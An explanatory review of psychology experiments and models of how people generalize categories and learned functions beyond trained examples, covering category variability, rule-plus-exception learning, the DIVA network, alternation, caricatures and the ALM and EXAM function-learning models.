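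In *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, Hsu and Griffiths (2010) showed participants a tight category with lines of 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 pixels, and a wide category with lines of 300, 375, 450, 525 and 600 pixels. A line of 225 pixels is halfway between the nearest members of the two categories, but it is on average 95 pixels away from the tight category's examples and 225 pixels away from the wide one's. With a λ of 0.01, the generalized context model assigns it to the tight category 69 percent of the time.

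A learner that fits a bell curve to each category reaches the opposite answer. The line is 6.7 standard deviations above the average of the tight category but only 2.1 below the average of the wide one, so it almost certainly belongs to the wide category. This learner places the boundary at about 176 pixels, just 26 pixels past the longest line in the tight category.

In 2001 Cohen, Nosofsky and Zaki tested which category people choose. *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework* (Seitz, Jarecki and Rieskamp, 2023) reports that people chose the wide category 63 percent of the time in an experiment with two features, but only 30 to 47 percent of the time in one with a single feature. Yang and Wu add that in an experiment where the tight category had one example, people chose the wide category more often when it had seven examples than when it had two. Cohen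 and colleagues found that people didn't always prefer the wide category, but they generally favored it more than the basic version of Nosofsky's model predicted.

### Making the spread visible

Stewart and Chater found that the result depended on whether people noticed the spread. They showed 64 students circles with a dot somewhere on the edge. The dot's position determined the category, with a standard deviation of 11 degrees in the tight category and 28 degrees in the wide one. There were eight examples of each. Some students saw them one at a time, and others saw them all together on a sheet of paper. Half of each group also got a hint that one category was more spread out, without being told which. The researchers then tested a dot exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories. The table shows how often people assigned it to the wide category:

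| | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 25% | 51% |
| Hint | 37% | 74% |

People who saw the examples one at a time behaved as the exemplar model predicts, and people who saw them together with a hint behaved as if they were comparing distributions. Stewart and Chater considered the explanation that people can use either method, then designed an experiment in which both models predicted no change. They moved the farthest members of the wide category farther away and left the nearest ones in place. In the exemplar model, these distant members were already too far to matter. In the distribution model, a shift in the category's average offset the wider spread.

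The average answer stayed the same, as both models predicted, but 19 of the 32 participants changed their answers by more than chance would explain. Of these, 15 chose the wide category less often and 4 chose it more often. A model that assigns each item to the category with the nearest average would predict fewer choices of the wide category, so it fits the direction of most of these changes. But it can't explain why a hint about spread should matter. Stewart and Chater suggested that people might judge items relative to one another, without access to their absolute sizes or positions.

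Yang and Wu found similar differences with musical tones. On average, 41 students assigned the tone midway between the categories to the tight category 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. But some students consistently chose the wide category, others consistently chose the tight one, and a third group's answers depended on the tone they had just heard. The average also changed with practice, falling from 68 percent in the first test block to 41 percent in the fifth. An average near 50 percent therefore doesn't show that people ignore spread.

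Exemplar models can also take spread into account. Yang and Wu note that Nosofsky's model can reproduce Rips's result if each category has its own λ, an idea they credit to Nosofsky and Johansen's *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*. In the example with the lines, raising λ to 0.05 only for the tight category makes the model assign the 225-pixel line to the wide category 94 percent of the time. Seitz and colleagues include spread directly by dividing squared distances by the category's variance. A gap of 75 pixels then counts for much less if the category's members typically differ by that much.

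They tested this version on 43 people, using circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. The tight category was in the middle of the feature space, and the wide category lay around it. For the critical items between the two categories, the standard model predicted the tight category 74 percent of the time, and the new version predicted the wide category 72 percent of the time. People chose the tight category 71 percent of the time. The standard model described 27 participants best, and the new version described 7 best. Even those 7 chose the wide category only 55 percent of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that an exemplar model can accommodate an effect of spread than that people show one.

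### Learning each category or only the contrast

Hsu and Griffiths proposed that people's use of a category's spread depends on what they are trying to learn. A "generative" learner works out what the members of each category are like, including how much they vary, and then judges which category would be more likely to produce the new item. A "discriminative" learner works out only how to tell the categories apart, and can often ignore how much each one varies because members far from the boundary provide little information about where the boundary is.

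Twenty-four students learned the two categories of lines as signs from two alien tribes. In the generative condition, an alien from one tribe appeared and then produced a sign. At the test, these students judged which alien was more likely to have produced each line. In the discriminative condition, the sign appeared first, and a single translator then reported which tribe it came from. At the test, these students judged which tribe each line belonged to. Both groups saw the same lines in the same sequence.

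The generative group assigned more of the in-between lines to the wide category, with the clearest differences at 216 and 233 pixels. This was the predicted direction, but the effect was smaller than in a model that fits bell curves. Hsu and Griffiths suggest that longer lines may look more alike than their lengths imply, or that some students in the generative group may still have learned only the contrast. Each group had twelve people, and the story, the order of events and the test question all differed between groups, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

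Their distinction also helps explain why the number of examples affects the two tasks differently. A generative learner in effect solves two one-category problems and then compares the answers, which is how Hendrickson and colleagues extended the Bayesian model to two categories. If people learned this way and assumed strong sampling, extra examples of A should have narrowed A in the two-category task as well. They did not, which suggests that many people learned mainly the contrast between the categories, or that they learned each category but assumed weak sampling. Giving Hsu and Griffiths's two stories to people who see either four or twelve examples of A would help decide between these explanations.

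People may also treat a two-category task as a one-category task. Yang and Huang (2021), in *Exemplar Account for Category Variability Effect*, propose that the preference for the wide category can arise when people consult only the tight one. People ask whether the item belongs to the tight category and, if it doesn't seem to, put it in the other. Seitz and colleagues suspect that their participants also treated the task as "A or not A", but accepted new items into the tight category unless the items were very unlike its members, which led to the opposite result. Where people put an in-between item would then depend on how strict they are about the tight category. For example, someone strict about quarters would call the three-inch object a pizza without considering how small a pizza can be.

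## Do people extend a category by resemblance or by a pattern?

Suppose someone knows that birds fly but penguins don't, and then sees an unfamiliar bird that looks slightly more like a penguin than like any other bird they know. They would guess that it can't fly if they go by resemblance, but that it can if they trust the general rule and treat penguins as an isolated exception. The generalized context model adds up similarities to stored examples, so it generalizes by resemblance. Items in the middle of a category are a poor test of whether people do the same, because the pattern and the nearest examples usually imply the same answer there. Their answers differ more often beyond the known examples, so most of the relevant experiments test extrapolation.

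### A rule with two exceptions

Erickson and Kruschke (1996), in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, taught people categories that combined a simple rule with two exceptions. In the full version, published in 1998, each item was a rectangle with one of ten heights and a vertical line at one of ten positions near its base. A single feature determined the category of ten of the twelve training items. If it was height, for example, taller rectangles formed one category and shorter ones another. The other two items broke the rule and had labels of their own, so people had to memorize them. Training took 406 trials with feedback, and the most extreme values didn't appear until the test.

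The most important comparison was between two kinds of test item that were equally far from the rule's dividing line, but one was closer to an exception than the other. People gave the exception's label to the closer item 11 percent of the time and to the other 10 percent of the time, so being closer to the exception made almost no difference. Erickson and Kruschke also report that people followed the rule for extreme items even when the most similar known item was an exception.

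They explained this with a hybrid model, later named ATRIUM. One part learns a dividing line on a single feature, and another stores individual examples. A third part, the gate, learns which of the two works better in each region of the feature space. The stored examples then determine the answer near an exception, and the rule determines it elsewhere. The model needs both parts because people in a second experiment generalized a rule more robustly when its examples appeared more often. A rule alone doesn't predict this, since the dividing line is the same however many examples support it.

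### Can stored examples imitate a rule?

An exemplar model can produce rule-like answers if it gives some features more weight than others. For two features, the generalized context model measures the distance between items *x* and *y* as

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *y*₂|,

where the attention weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. If the rule uses feature 1 and a learner attends almost only to that feature, *w*₂ is close to 0. An item that is closer to an exception on feature 2 then gains almost nothing from it. The 10 and 11 percent therefore don't refute the model by themselves, and the case against it rested on its poor fit to the full set of 50 test items.

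In 2000 Nosofsky and Johansen confirmed the poor fit but proposed another cause. To help people with a difficult task, the original displays had included numbers that gave the exact value of each feature. People may have stored these numbers along with the rectangles, which would change how similar the items seemed. Nosofsky and Johansen repeated the experiment without the numbers and analyzed the 96 of 156 participants who learned the categories well enough:

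| | Numbers shown (1998) | No numbers (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Exception's label for the item closer to the exception | 11% | 34% |
| Exception's label for the item farther from it | 10% | 4% |
| Variation in answers explained by the hybrid model | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Variation explained by the generalized context model | 89.9% | 97.3% |

Without the numbers, people were much more likely to give the exception's label to the item closer to it, though about two thirds of the answers for that item still went to other labels. The exemplar model also fitted almost as well as the hybrid, with only three adjustable values to the hybrid's eight. Nosofsky and Johansen argued that these data gave no strong reason to add a separate system for rules, but they didn't claim that their model was better.

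Erickson and Kruschke reported rule-like extrapolation again in 2002. In 2007 Rodrigues and Murre showed that exemplar models could reproduce it if each stored example had its own generalization gradient or its own attention weights. For example, suppose a new item is 3 units from an exception and 4 units from the nearest example of the rule, and ignore all other examples. If the gradients have the same steepness, λ = 1, the similarities are 0.050 and 0.018, and the model gives the exception's label 73 percent of the time. If λ is 2 for the exception, its similarity drops to 0.0025, and the model gives its label 12 percent of the time.

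Rodrigues and Murre also found that this works only if the model's choices are sensitive to small differences between values near zero. In the example, the two similarities differ by a factor of seven but by only 0.016 in absolute terms. A choice based on their ratio clearly favors the rule, while one based on their difference would be close to chance. A steep gradient limits an exception's influence to items very close to it, as does the hybrid's gate. The repaired exemplar model and the hybrid therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest.

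Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008), in *Rule-based extrapolation*, replied with a new experiment of the same type. People again extrapolated by the rule. The revised exemplar model did not account for their answers, which a hybrid model described better. Rodrigues and Murre had designed their revision knowing the earlier results, so its failure on new data is more serious than a poor fit to the old data would have been.

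Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) also suggest that when people use a rule, a known example influences them only if the new item looks very similar to it. In *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, they found this influence when they made the new items look more like the training items than in their first experiment. By this account, the unfamiliar bird would have to look very much like a penguin before people doubted that it could fly.

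### A layout with one corner missing

People can easily put a rule such as "tall rectangles" into words. Conaway and Kurtz (2017), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, used a layout in which the simplest rules agree with resemblance and only a more complex pattern disagrees. The items were squares that varied in size and shade. In one version, people learned these categories:

| | Light | Dark |
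|---|---|---|
| Small | Alpha | Beta |
| Large | never shown | Alpha |

The researchers showed each of the two Beta examples twice as often as each of the four Alpha examples, so that both categories were equally common. After 96 trials with feedback, people classified 49 squares without feedback, including nine from the missing corner.

By city-block distance, the central square in that corner is on average 1.67 units from the Alphas and 3 units from the Betas. If we treat every example as lying at its category's average distance, the generalized context model calls the square an Alpha with probability

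*P*(Alpha) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.33λ)).

This is 0.79 if λ is 1, and it never falls below one half. Changing the attention weights doesn't reverse the preference either. A large light square differs from the small Alphas only in size and from the large Alphas only in shade, but it differs from the Betas in both, so the Betas are never closer than either group of Alphas, whatever the weights. Replacing the stored examples with category averages also leaves the preference in place, because the average Alpha is in the middle of the layout and still closer to the missing corner than the Betas are.

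A learner who noticed how the features combine could reach the other answer. Among the squares shown, changing either the size or the shade of a Beta makes it an Alpha. If changing one feature always switches the category, a large light square must be a Beta.

Conaway and Kurtz counted people as extending Beta if they assigned at least six of the nine squares to it. Across three experiments, most people followed proximity, but a large minority extended the more distant category:

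| Experiment | Participants | Followed proximity | Extended the distant category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| 2A | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| 2B | 31 | 15 | 14 |

Some people might have reached six by guessing. A person who tosses a coin for each square has a 25 percent chance of calling at least six of them Betas and a 49 percent chance of calling four or five of them Betas. If everyone in Experiment 1 had guessed, about 15 people would have called four or five squares Betas, but only one did. Experiment 2A tested this more directly by adding three untrained regions even farther from the examples. The people who had extended Beta into the original corner also answered systematically in the new regions, assigning one mainly to Beta and the other two mainly to Alpha, which someone who guesses whenever an item is unfamiliar would not do.

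Training may also have changed which squares seemed similar to participants. If they had learned to notice which diagonal of the layout a square is on, a large light square and a small dark one would share a feature. In Experiment 2B, participants therefore rated the similarity of pairs of squares after the test. Only two of the 14 people who had extended Beta rated the untrained squares as more similar to the Betas than to the Alphas, so most had apparently put the squares in a category whose examples did not look more similar than the other category's. The evidence that they found the Alphas more similar is weaker. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to one extreme participant, found a reliable difference in that direction, but an ordinary *t*-test did not.

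### How one network can give both answers

The experiments tested a prediction from DIVA (short for "divergent autoencoder"), a neural network that Kurtz introduced in 2007. DIVA passes an item's features through a hidden layer that all categories share, then produces a reconstruction of them through a separate output channel for each category. Training adjusts the connections to reduce the error of the correct category's channel, so the Alpha channel learns to reproduce Alphas and the Beta channel Betas. DIVA tends to put a new item in the category whose channel reproduces it with less error. It doesn't compare the item with stored ones.

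A simplified version shows how the same training can lead to different answers. Let each item be (size, shade), where −1 means small or dark and +1 means large or light. The Alphas are then (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), the Betas are (−1, −1), and the missing corner is (+1, +1). Suppose the hidden layer keeps only the size, *s*. The Alpha channel can reproduce every Alpha by outputting (*s*, −*s*), since small Alphas are light and large ones are dark.

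The Beta channel has more freedom, because all the Betas it has seen are small and dark. It can give the output (−1, −1) for every item, or it can give (*s*, *s*), which makes small squares dark and large squares light. For the missing corner, the squared errors are:

| Output of the Beta channel | Alpha error | Beta error | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (−1, −1) | 4 | 8 | Alpha |
| (*s*, *s*) | 4 | 0 | Beta |

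Both versions reproduce all the training squares perfectly and classify them correctly. They differ only in what the Beta channel has learned about size and shade, which a few Betas from one corner can't determine. In the full model, the outcome depends on the random starting connections and the order of the examples. Conaway and Kurtz trained DIVA 2,000 times at each of many settings. In every network they examined that had extended Beta, all the hidden units encoded only one of the two features.

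DIVA predicted both kinds of answer before the experiments, which is good evidence for it. Its match with the proportion of people who gave each answer is weaker evidence, because the model's proportions change with its settings and nobody measured the corresponding quantities in people. For example, extending Beta was especially common in networks with two to five hidden units and a high learning rate.

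People may also have used verbal rules. The rule "small and light, or large and dark, is Alpha, and everything else is Beta" puts the missing corner in Beta. The simpler rule "small and dark is Beta, and everything else is Alpha" puts it in Alpha. Conaway and Kurtz point out that the leading rule-based model tries simpler rules first, so it has difficulty explaining why so many people extended Beta. But the simpler rule could explain why others chose Alpha, which is also the answer that resemblance predicts, so some of them may have used a rule rather than resemblance.

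### Continuing an alternation

Suppose the Daxes have sizes 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the Wugs have sizes 3, 4, 7 and 8. An object of size 9 is closest to a Wug, but if the categories continue to alternate in pairs, it is a Dax.

With a single feature and an exponential gradient, the exemplar model can't continue this pattern. Each Wug is exactly two units larger than one of the Daxes. For any object larger than 8, each Wug is therefore two units closer than the matching Dax, and its similarity is *e*^(2λ) times as high. Adding up the examples gives

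*S*(Wug) / *S*(Dax) = *e*^(2λ).

The formula no longer includes the new object's size. If λ is 1, the model classifies the object as a Wug 88 percent of the time, whether its size is 9 or 900. Giving each example its own gradient could make the answer switch a limited number of times, but not alternate indefinitely. A single dividing line between 6 and 7 couldn't produce the alternation either, because everything above the line would be a Wug.

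In three experiments, Kurtz and Wetzel (2021), in *On the Generalization of Simple Alternating Category Structures*, trained people on regions that alternated in this way and tested them on items outside the trained range. People often continued the alternation. Wetzel and Kurtz (2018), in *Human generalization of an alternating category structure*, had already found that a large portion of participants did so with items that had one or two features.

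These people could have learned about particular sizes or the more abstract relation that the category switches at regular intervals. *Alternation as a Relational Category* (Glass, Longo and Kurtz, 2023) tested this with tasks increasingly unlike the training. People extended the alternation across spaces with several features and into more distant regions. They also readily used alternation in a later task that didn't involve classification. Remembering which sizes were Daxes would help little in such a task, so the result suggests that at least some people had learned the relation itself.

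Whether it is correct to continue an alternating pattern depends on what produced the pattern. Tides can make a harbor deep enough for a ship at some hours and too shallow at others, so a captain who has watched two cycles has good reason to expect a third. But if someone sorted objects into Daxes and Wugs arbitrarily, the next region could belong to either category. As with Goodman's emeralds, the examples fit many continuations. The experiments show which continuations people prefer, but not whether they are justified.

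### Best examples that nobody has seen

In the experiments described so far, people decided which category an item belonged to. People can also judge how good an example an item is, and the best example of a category needn't be an average member. In 1985, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied the category of foods to avoid on a diet, in which foods with more calories are better examples. Later researchers found a similar preference for extreme members when people learn to tell two neighboring categories apart, and they call the resulting mental representations caricatures.

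Silliman and Kurtz (2021), in *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, asked whether the best example of a category can lie beyond all the examples a learner has seen. Their participants learned two overlapping categories of squares that differed mainly in shade. About 40 percent of each category's examples were in the overlap, and accuracy in the last training block was only about 70 percent. Participants then saw pairs of squares from the same category and chose the more representative square in each pair.

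Each critical pair had two squares that had not appeared in training, one with a shade inside the trained range and one with a shade beyond it. In one category, 54 of 65 people chose the square beyond the range, and in the other, 55 did. This preference had mostly not shown up when people classified the squares earlier, because they did well on both kinds.

An exemplar model with an exponential gradient has trouble explaining this. Suppose all the Daxes have size 4 and all the Wugs have size 6. Moving a new object from size 3 to size 1 makes it less similar to both, but the ratio of the two similarities stays the same, so the model doesn't treat size 1 as a better Dax than size 3. If similarity falls as *e*^(−*d*²/10) instead, the odds in favor of Dax rise from 2.2 to 1 at size 3 to 5 to 1 at size 1. Silliman and Kurtz acknowledge that a bell-shaped gradient like this might let exemplar models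 explain the preference. It wouldn't explain alternation, though, because it favors the outermost category more strongly as distance grows.

Two other theories predict the preference more directly. In a boundary model, an item is a better example the farther it lies from the line between the categories. In a model with adaptive reference points, each category has an ideal example that moves during training, away from the other category but not too far from its own members. The ideal can end up beyond the farthest known member, but items far beyond the ideal should be worse examples.

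To distinguish between these two theories, Silliman and Kurtz made size the important feature in a second experiment and used much more extreme squares. The training squares were 3.52 to 6.58 centimeters across, and the extreme test squares were 0.5 and 16 centimeters. People still preferred the extreme square to one from inside the trained range, by 48 to 26 for small squares and 54 to 20 for large ones. Both majorities were smaller than in the first experiment, but they were in the direction the boundary model predicts.

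The same people preferred the huge square to less extreme squares that were also untrained, but they didn't reliably prefer the tiny one. A boundary model can't easily explain this difference, whereas adaptive reference points can settle at different distances for the two categories. Silliman and Kurtz conclude that the data aren't enough to choose between the theories and that people may use more than one method.

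The second experiment also excluded the 23 percent of remaining participants who had not scored above chance by the end of training, so its results may apply mainly to people who learn this sort of task well. Choosing the more representative of two squares also doesn't show where a category ends. Someone can prefer a 16-centimeter square to a 5-centimeter one without having any view on a 50-centimeter one. In a 1991 study, Nosofsky found that people preferred familiar items to unseen extreme ones, but they had seen the familiar items especially often, which itself makes an item seem more typical.

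### What resemblance can still explain

Exemplar theorists can point out that most people did not extend the distant category. Across the three experiments with a missing corner, 56 of 91 people followed proximity and 31 extended the distant category. In the rule-plus-exception task without numbers, people gave the exception's label to the item closer to the exception more than eight times as often as to the other item. A theory in which everyone looks for patterns would explain these results as poorly as a theory based only on resemblance explains the minority who extended the distant category.

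Differences between people don't by themselves refute exemplar models. Nosofsky and Johansen reanalyzed an experiment in which 227 people learned categories with four features and then classified new items in many ways. The standard version of the generalized context model failed to predict how common each pattern of answers was. When they allowed five groups of people to attend to the features differently, the model explained 88 percent of the variation. But differences in attention can't explain the missing corner, because no attention weights make the Betas the closer category.

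Another defense is that people learn during the test. Someone might guess "Beta" for the first large light square, remember that answer as if it were an example, and classify the next eight squares by their similarity to it. Zaki and Nosofsky described such an effect in 2007. Conaway and Kurtz consider it unlikely here because people had learned the categories almost perfectly and the test was short. Some of those who extended Beta had even called their first untrained square an Alpha. However, Conaway and Kurtz did not test the explanation directly. A direct test could give each person only one square from the missing corner, so that there would be no earlier answer to copy.

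Exemplar theorists can also propose that people learn new features. If a learner recorded each object's position in the alternating cycle instead of its size, sizes 1, 5 and 9 would have the same value, and an exemplar model would correctly continue the pattern. The similarity ratings count against one such feature in the missing-corner task, but they don't rule out others. But the right features can make any answer look like resemblance, just as they can make any category convex. The model would then need a separate account of how people find the feature, and that account would have to explain the pattern.

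The materials in these experiments may also encourage people to extend a pattern. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people use rules when items are easy to confuse and stored examples when items are distinct. Gray squares of slightly different sizes are easy to confuse, unlike words, tools and dogs. A higher proportion of people may therefore extend a pattern in these experiments than would with many everyday categories.

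In the missing-corner experiments, 87 of the 91 people fell into one of the two groups, so an average probability of choosing Beta would describe almost nobody. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues propose in *Individual differences in learning and transfer* that some people tend to memorize examples while others look for the rule behind them.

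## How do people continue a learned relation past the range they saw?

When someone puts a new square in one of two categories, their answer shows which label they prefer, but not how far they have extended a pattern. Researchers can measure this with a function learning task, in which people learn to predict a quantity, such as how strongly a dose of a drug will affect a patient. A function has exactly one output for each input, so researchers can measure how far each prediction is from the correct value and compare errors inside and outside the trained range on the same scale.

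A learner can also use a learned relation to estimate where a category ends. Suppose a dose is safe if it keeps a patient's arousal below 200, and a learner has seen only safe doses, from 30 to 70. The label "safe" alone doesn't show where safety ends. But if arousal rose steadily from 96 at a dose of 30 to 184 at a dose of 70, the learner can estimate that it will reach 200 at a dose of about 77. This estimate doesn't require seeing an unsafe dose, but it does assume that arousal keeps rising at the same rate.

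### Inside and outside the trained range

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, gave 108 students a task of this kind. A bar on a screen showed the amount of an unknown substance, from 0 to 100. The students set a second bar, from 0 to 250, to the level of arousal they expected, and then saw the correct level. For one group the relation was a straight line, *y* = 2.2*x* + 30. For another it was an exponential curve that gradually leveled off, and for a third it was a quadratic arch that peaked at 50. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 for new amounts inside that range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

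By the end of training, students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units. Their predictions for new amounts inside the range were off by 3.2 units, almost as accurate as those for the amounts they had trained on. Outside the range, their predictions went well past the outputs they had learned, in the right direction, but with larger errors. Both above and below the range, they guessed too low for the line and too high for the two curves.

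The errors were especially large for the arch. At the most extreme amounts, 1 and 99, the correct answer was about 10. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and their predictions there averaged 63 and 81. Five others extrapolated only below the range. The last two repeated outputs they had learned instead of extrapolating. Training and interpolation scores alone would not have revealed these differences.

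The number of distinct amounts in training made no reliable difference to how well students interpolated or extrapolated. They saw 8, 20 or 50 amounts, repeated so that everyone had 200 trials. In a second experiment, 24 students learned an arch-shaped relation, supposedly between a hormone and the height of a plant. The instructions told them only to learn each pair and didn't mention any relation. They extrapolated in nearly the same way as students in the first experiment, so people extrapolate without being told to look for a pattern.

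### Recalling an output or continuing a slope

DeLosh and colleagues compared several models with these results. The associative learning model (ALM) is a small network that extends an exemplar model of categorization. It has an input unit for each possible amount and an output unit for each possible response. A new amount *x* activates each input unit *x*ᵢ according to how close it is:

*a*ᵢ = *e*^(−γ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²),

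where γ sets how steeply activation falls with distance. Training strengthens the connections from units near the amount shown to units near the correct output. To respond, the network takes an average of the possible outputs, weighted by how active each output unit is.

In the straight-line task with eight training amounts, the amounts 59 and 64 had outputs of 160 and 171. For a new amount of 61.5, halfway between them, ALM predicts about 165.5, close to the correct answer of 165.3. For an amount of 90, the correct answer is 228, but ALM predicts about 183, the output of the closest trained amount, 69.5. Its prediction is a weighted average of learned outputs, which can hardly exceed the largest of them. A flatter activation curve lets the model extrapolate slightly further, but no setting that the researchers tried came close to matching the students' responses.

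The extrapolation-association model (EXAM) learns in the same way but responds differently. It finds the trained amount most similar to the new one, recalls the outputs for that amount and its neighbors, and calculates the slope between them. It then continues along that slope. Beyond the end of the range, with *x*₁ as the last trained amount, *x*₂ as the one before it, and *m* as the recalled output, the answer is

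*m*(*x*₁) + (*x* − *x*₁) · (*m*(*x*₁) − *m*(*x*₂)) / (*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The last two amounts were 64 and 69.5, with outputs of 171 and 183, so the slope is 12/5.5, or 2.18. For an amount of 90, EXAM predicts 183 + 20.5 × 2.18, or about 228.

The same procedure explains why students guessed too high for the arch. Its last two examples had outputs of 194 and 178, and a straight line through them reaches 92 at an amount of 99, which is much closer to the students' 81 than to the correct 10.

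EXAM explains the students' low guesses for the line as a result of imperfect memory. The amounts at the ends of the range have trained neighbors on only one side, so the network learns them more slowly and recalls outputs that are too low. If it recalls 181 instead of 183 for the last amount, the slope drops to 1.82 and the answer at 90 drops to 218, an error of 10. A learner that took its slope from the lowest and highest examples would miss by only 3 after the same slip.

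Students were less accurate outside the training range than inside it, which suggests they had not worked out the formula for the line. EXAM accounted for the errors best overall. The researchers had set its adjustable values from the training trials alone, which makes this better evidence than a fit to the test answers would have been. However, EXAM did less well below the training range of the line. When it used the same values for all three functions, it continued the line correctly, whereas the students guessed too low. McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005), in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, again found that EXAM did best in a wider comparison, but both of them had helped to create it.

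### Waves and separate regions

EXAM extrapolates in a straight line, so it can't continue a wave, but Lewis Bott and Evan Heit found in 2004 that people can. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, describe their participants as surprisingly accurate compared with those in other studies. Like the people who continued an alternation between two categories, those who continued the wave must have learned something about the whole pattern, because the slope at its edge doesn't show where the next turn comes.

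EXAM also has trouble when different functions apply to different regions. An electricity company, for example, may charge one rate for the first 200 units each month and a higher rate after that. In *Population of Linear Experts*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) propose that people divide such knowledge into separate parts, which may contradict one another. In their model, a learner stores several straight lines and learns which one goes with which inputs. EXAM can still handle some relations with a bend. In *Impact of Training Variability on Visuomotor Function Learning and Extrapolation*, Gorman and Goldstone (2024) note that it accounts well for how people learn and continue a V shape, whose arms are straight.

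The preference for straight lines may also depend on how people see the examples. People expect most relations to be linear when examples appear one at a time, but they can continue complicated curves when a scatterplot shows all the points. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* compares the two tasks and attributes the difference to the availability of the data. Someone who can recall only the last few pairs has little information besides their slope from which to predict the next value.

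Byun's *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* found that people tended to fall back on beliefs from outside the experiment when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the trained function very well. A learner's bias can therefore have little effect inside the trained range, where feedback corrects it, but a large effect outside it.

### Rule learners and example learners

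The two students who only repeated learned outputs behaved like ALM. DeLosh and colleagues suggested that people may differ in how often they continue the slope. In 2014 McDaniel and colleagues sorted people into "rule learners" and "exemplar learners" by how they extrapolated, and tested whether the difference carried over to other tasks.

Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, repeated the sorting task with a story about an organism on Mars that absorbs one substance and releases another. The relation was V-shaped, with its lowest output, about 10, at an input of 100. The output rose by 2.2 for each unit in either direction. Participants trained on odd inputs between 80 and 120, then made predictions for inputs as low as 50 and as high as 150. For an input of 140, at least three answers fit the training:

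| What the learner does | Prediction for 140 |
|---|---|
| Continues the arms of the V | 98 |
| Continues a zigzag that turns every 20 units | 10 |
| Repeats the output of the nearest trained input | 51 |

Of the 71 people who learned the trained pairs well enough, 16 continued the V, 12 continued the zigzag, and the researchers classified the other 43 as exemplar learners. Counting only the V as correct would have meant mistaking the 12 for people who had found no pattern. But continuing the V is weak evidence of an abstract rule, because EXAM would also produce 98 by following the slope of the nearest arm, whereas continuing the zigzag requires more than a local slope.

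McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners were less likely than exemplar learners to be swayed by incidental features when classifying new items. After training on an abstract category, only rule learners did well on a new classification task. The difference may also matter in classrooms. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2022) recount in *Learning Introductory Biology* that in earlier studies of chemistry classes, students who looked for underlying principles did better on exam questions that required transferring what they had learned, but not on questions that tested retention.

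Herzog and Goldwater gave people four other tasks that distinguish the two approaches, such as classifying pairs of shapes. People who extrapolated the function also tended to take a rule-based or relational approach to these tasks, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.40. This suggests a tendency that persists across tasks but doesn't determine what someone will do in any one of them. McDaniel and colleagues had also linked rule learning to working memory, which would make sense if finding a rule requires holding several examples in mind. Herzog and Goldwater found almost no correlation between rule learning and working memory, though they are more confident that the two are distinct than that they are unrelated.

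"Exemplar learner" may also be a misleading name for some of these people. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants how they had approached the shapes, 17 said they had looked for a rule and failed to find one. Others may find the rule but not use it. Said and Fischer had 511 people predict the decline of bacteria that died off faster and faster, and pick the matching curve from a set of pictures. Among people whose predictions stayed flat, 46 percent picked the right curve, as did 61 percent of those who had continued a straight line. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

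In a second experiment, some people drew their predictions on a grid instead of typing numbers. About half of them drew a curve of roughly the right kind, while fewer than a fifth of those who typed numbers extrapolated by the rule. But the size of this gap depends on how strictly the drawings are judged. When Said and Fischer required the drawn curve to get steeper at every step, only 20 percent of the people who drew met the standard for one curve and 29 percent for the other. A poor extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that someone missed the pattern, but it's less clear how many people the usual test misclassifies.

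### Does varied training help?

A learner who continues the slope at the edge of the trained range gains little from seeing 50 inputs instead of 8, which fits what DeLosh and colleagues found. With very few inputs, people may not extrapolate at all. In a 2015 experiment described by Gorman and Goldstone, Loes van Dam and Marc Ernst trained people to point to a position that depended on how spiky a shape was. Whether people had trained on two shapes or five, they responded to more extreme shapes much as they had to the nearest trained one. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* discusses a proposal that people memorize pairs when examples are sparse and abstract a function when they are dense. The results from DeLosh and van Dam are compatible with a threshold between five and eight examples, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to establish one.

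Results on varied practice are also mixed. In *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice* (2022), Gorman and Goldstone studied the benefits of varied practice in a projectile-launching task and pointed out that much earlier research had neglected how similar the training and test items were. *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning* (2024) concludes that varied training lets people use a learned movement more flexibly, possibly because it keeps habits from forming.

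In three newer experiments, however, Gorman and Goldstone found that varied training did not make people more accurate at speeds they hadn't practiced. People launched a ball so that it would hit a wall at a target speed. In the first experiment, one group practiced only speeds of 800 to 1,000, while the varied group split the same number of throws, 90, among that band and two faster ones. Both groups then aimed for slower speeds. The second experiment instead tested speeds faster than those practiced, and the third used both directions but told people only whether a throw was too soft, too hard or right. At the unpracticed speeds, the varied group's estimated error was larger by about 105 units in the first experiment, 61 in the second and only 5 to 12 in the third.

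Varied training did have one benefit in the third experiment, where it led people who had practiced slow speeds to adjust their throws more to the target. Across all the targets, the throws of those with varied practice sped up by about 77 units for every 100-unit rise in the target, compared with 39 for those who had practiced a single speed. The first two experiments showed no such benefit.

The single-target group had three times as much practice on the band closest to the test, which may explain its greater accuracy. These results therefore don't show that variety itself is harmful. Giving both groups equal practice on that band would separate the effect of variety from that of extra practice, although the varied group would then need more throws in total.

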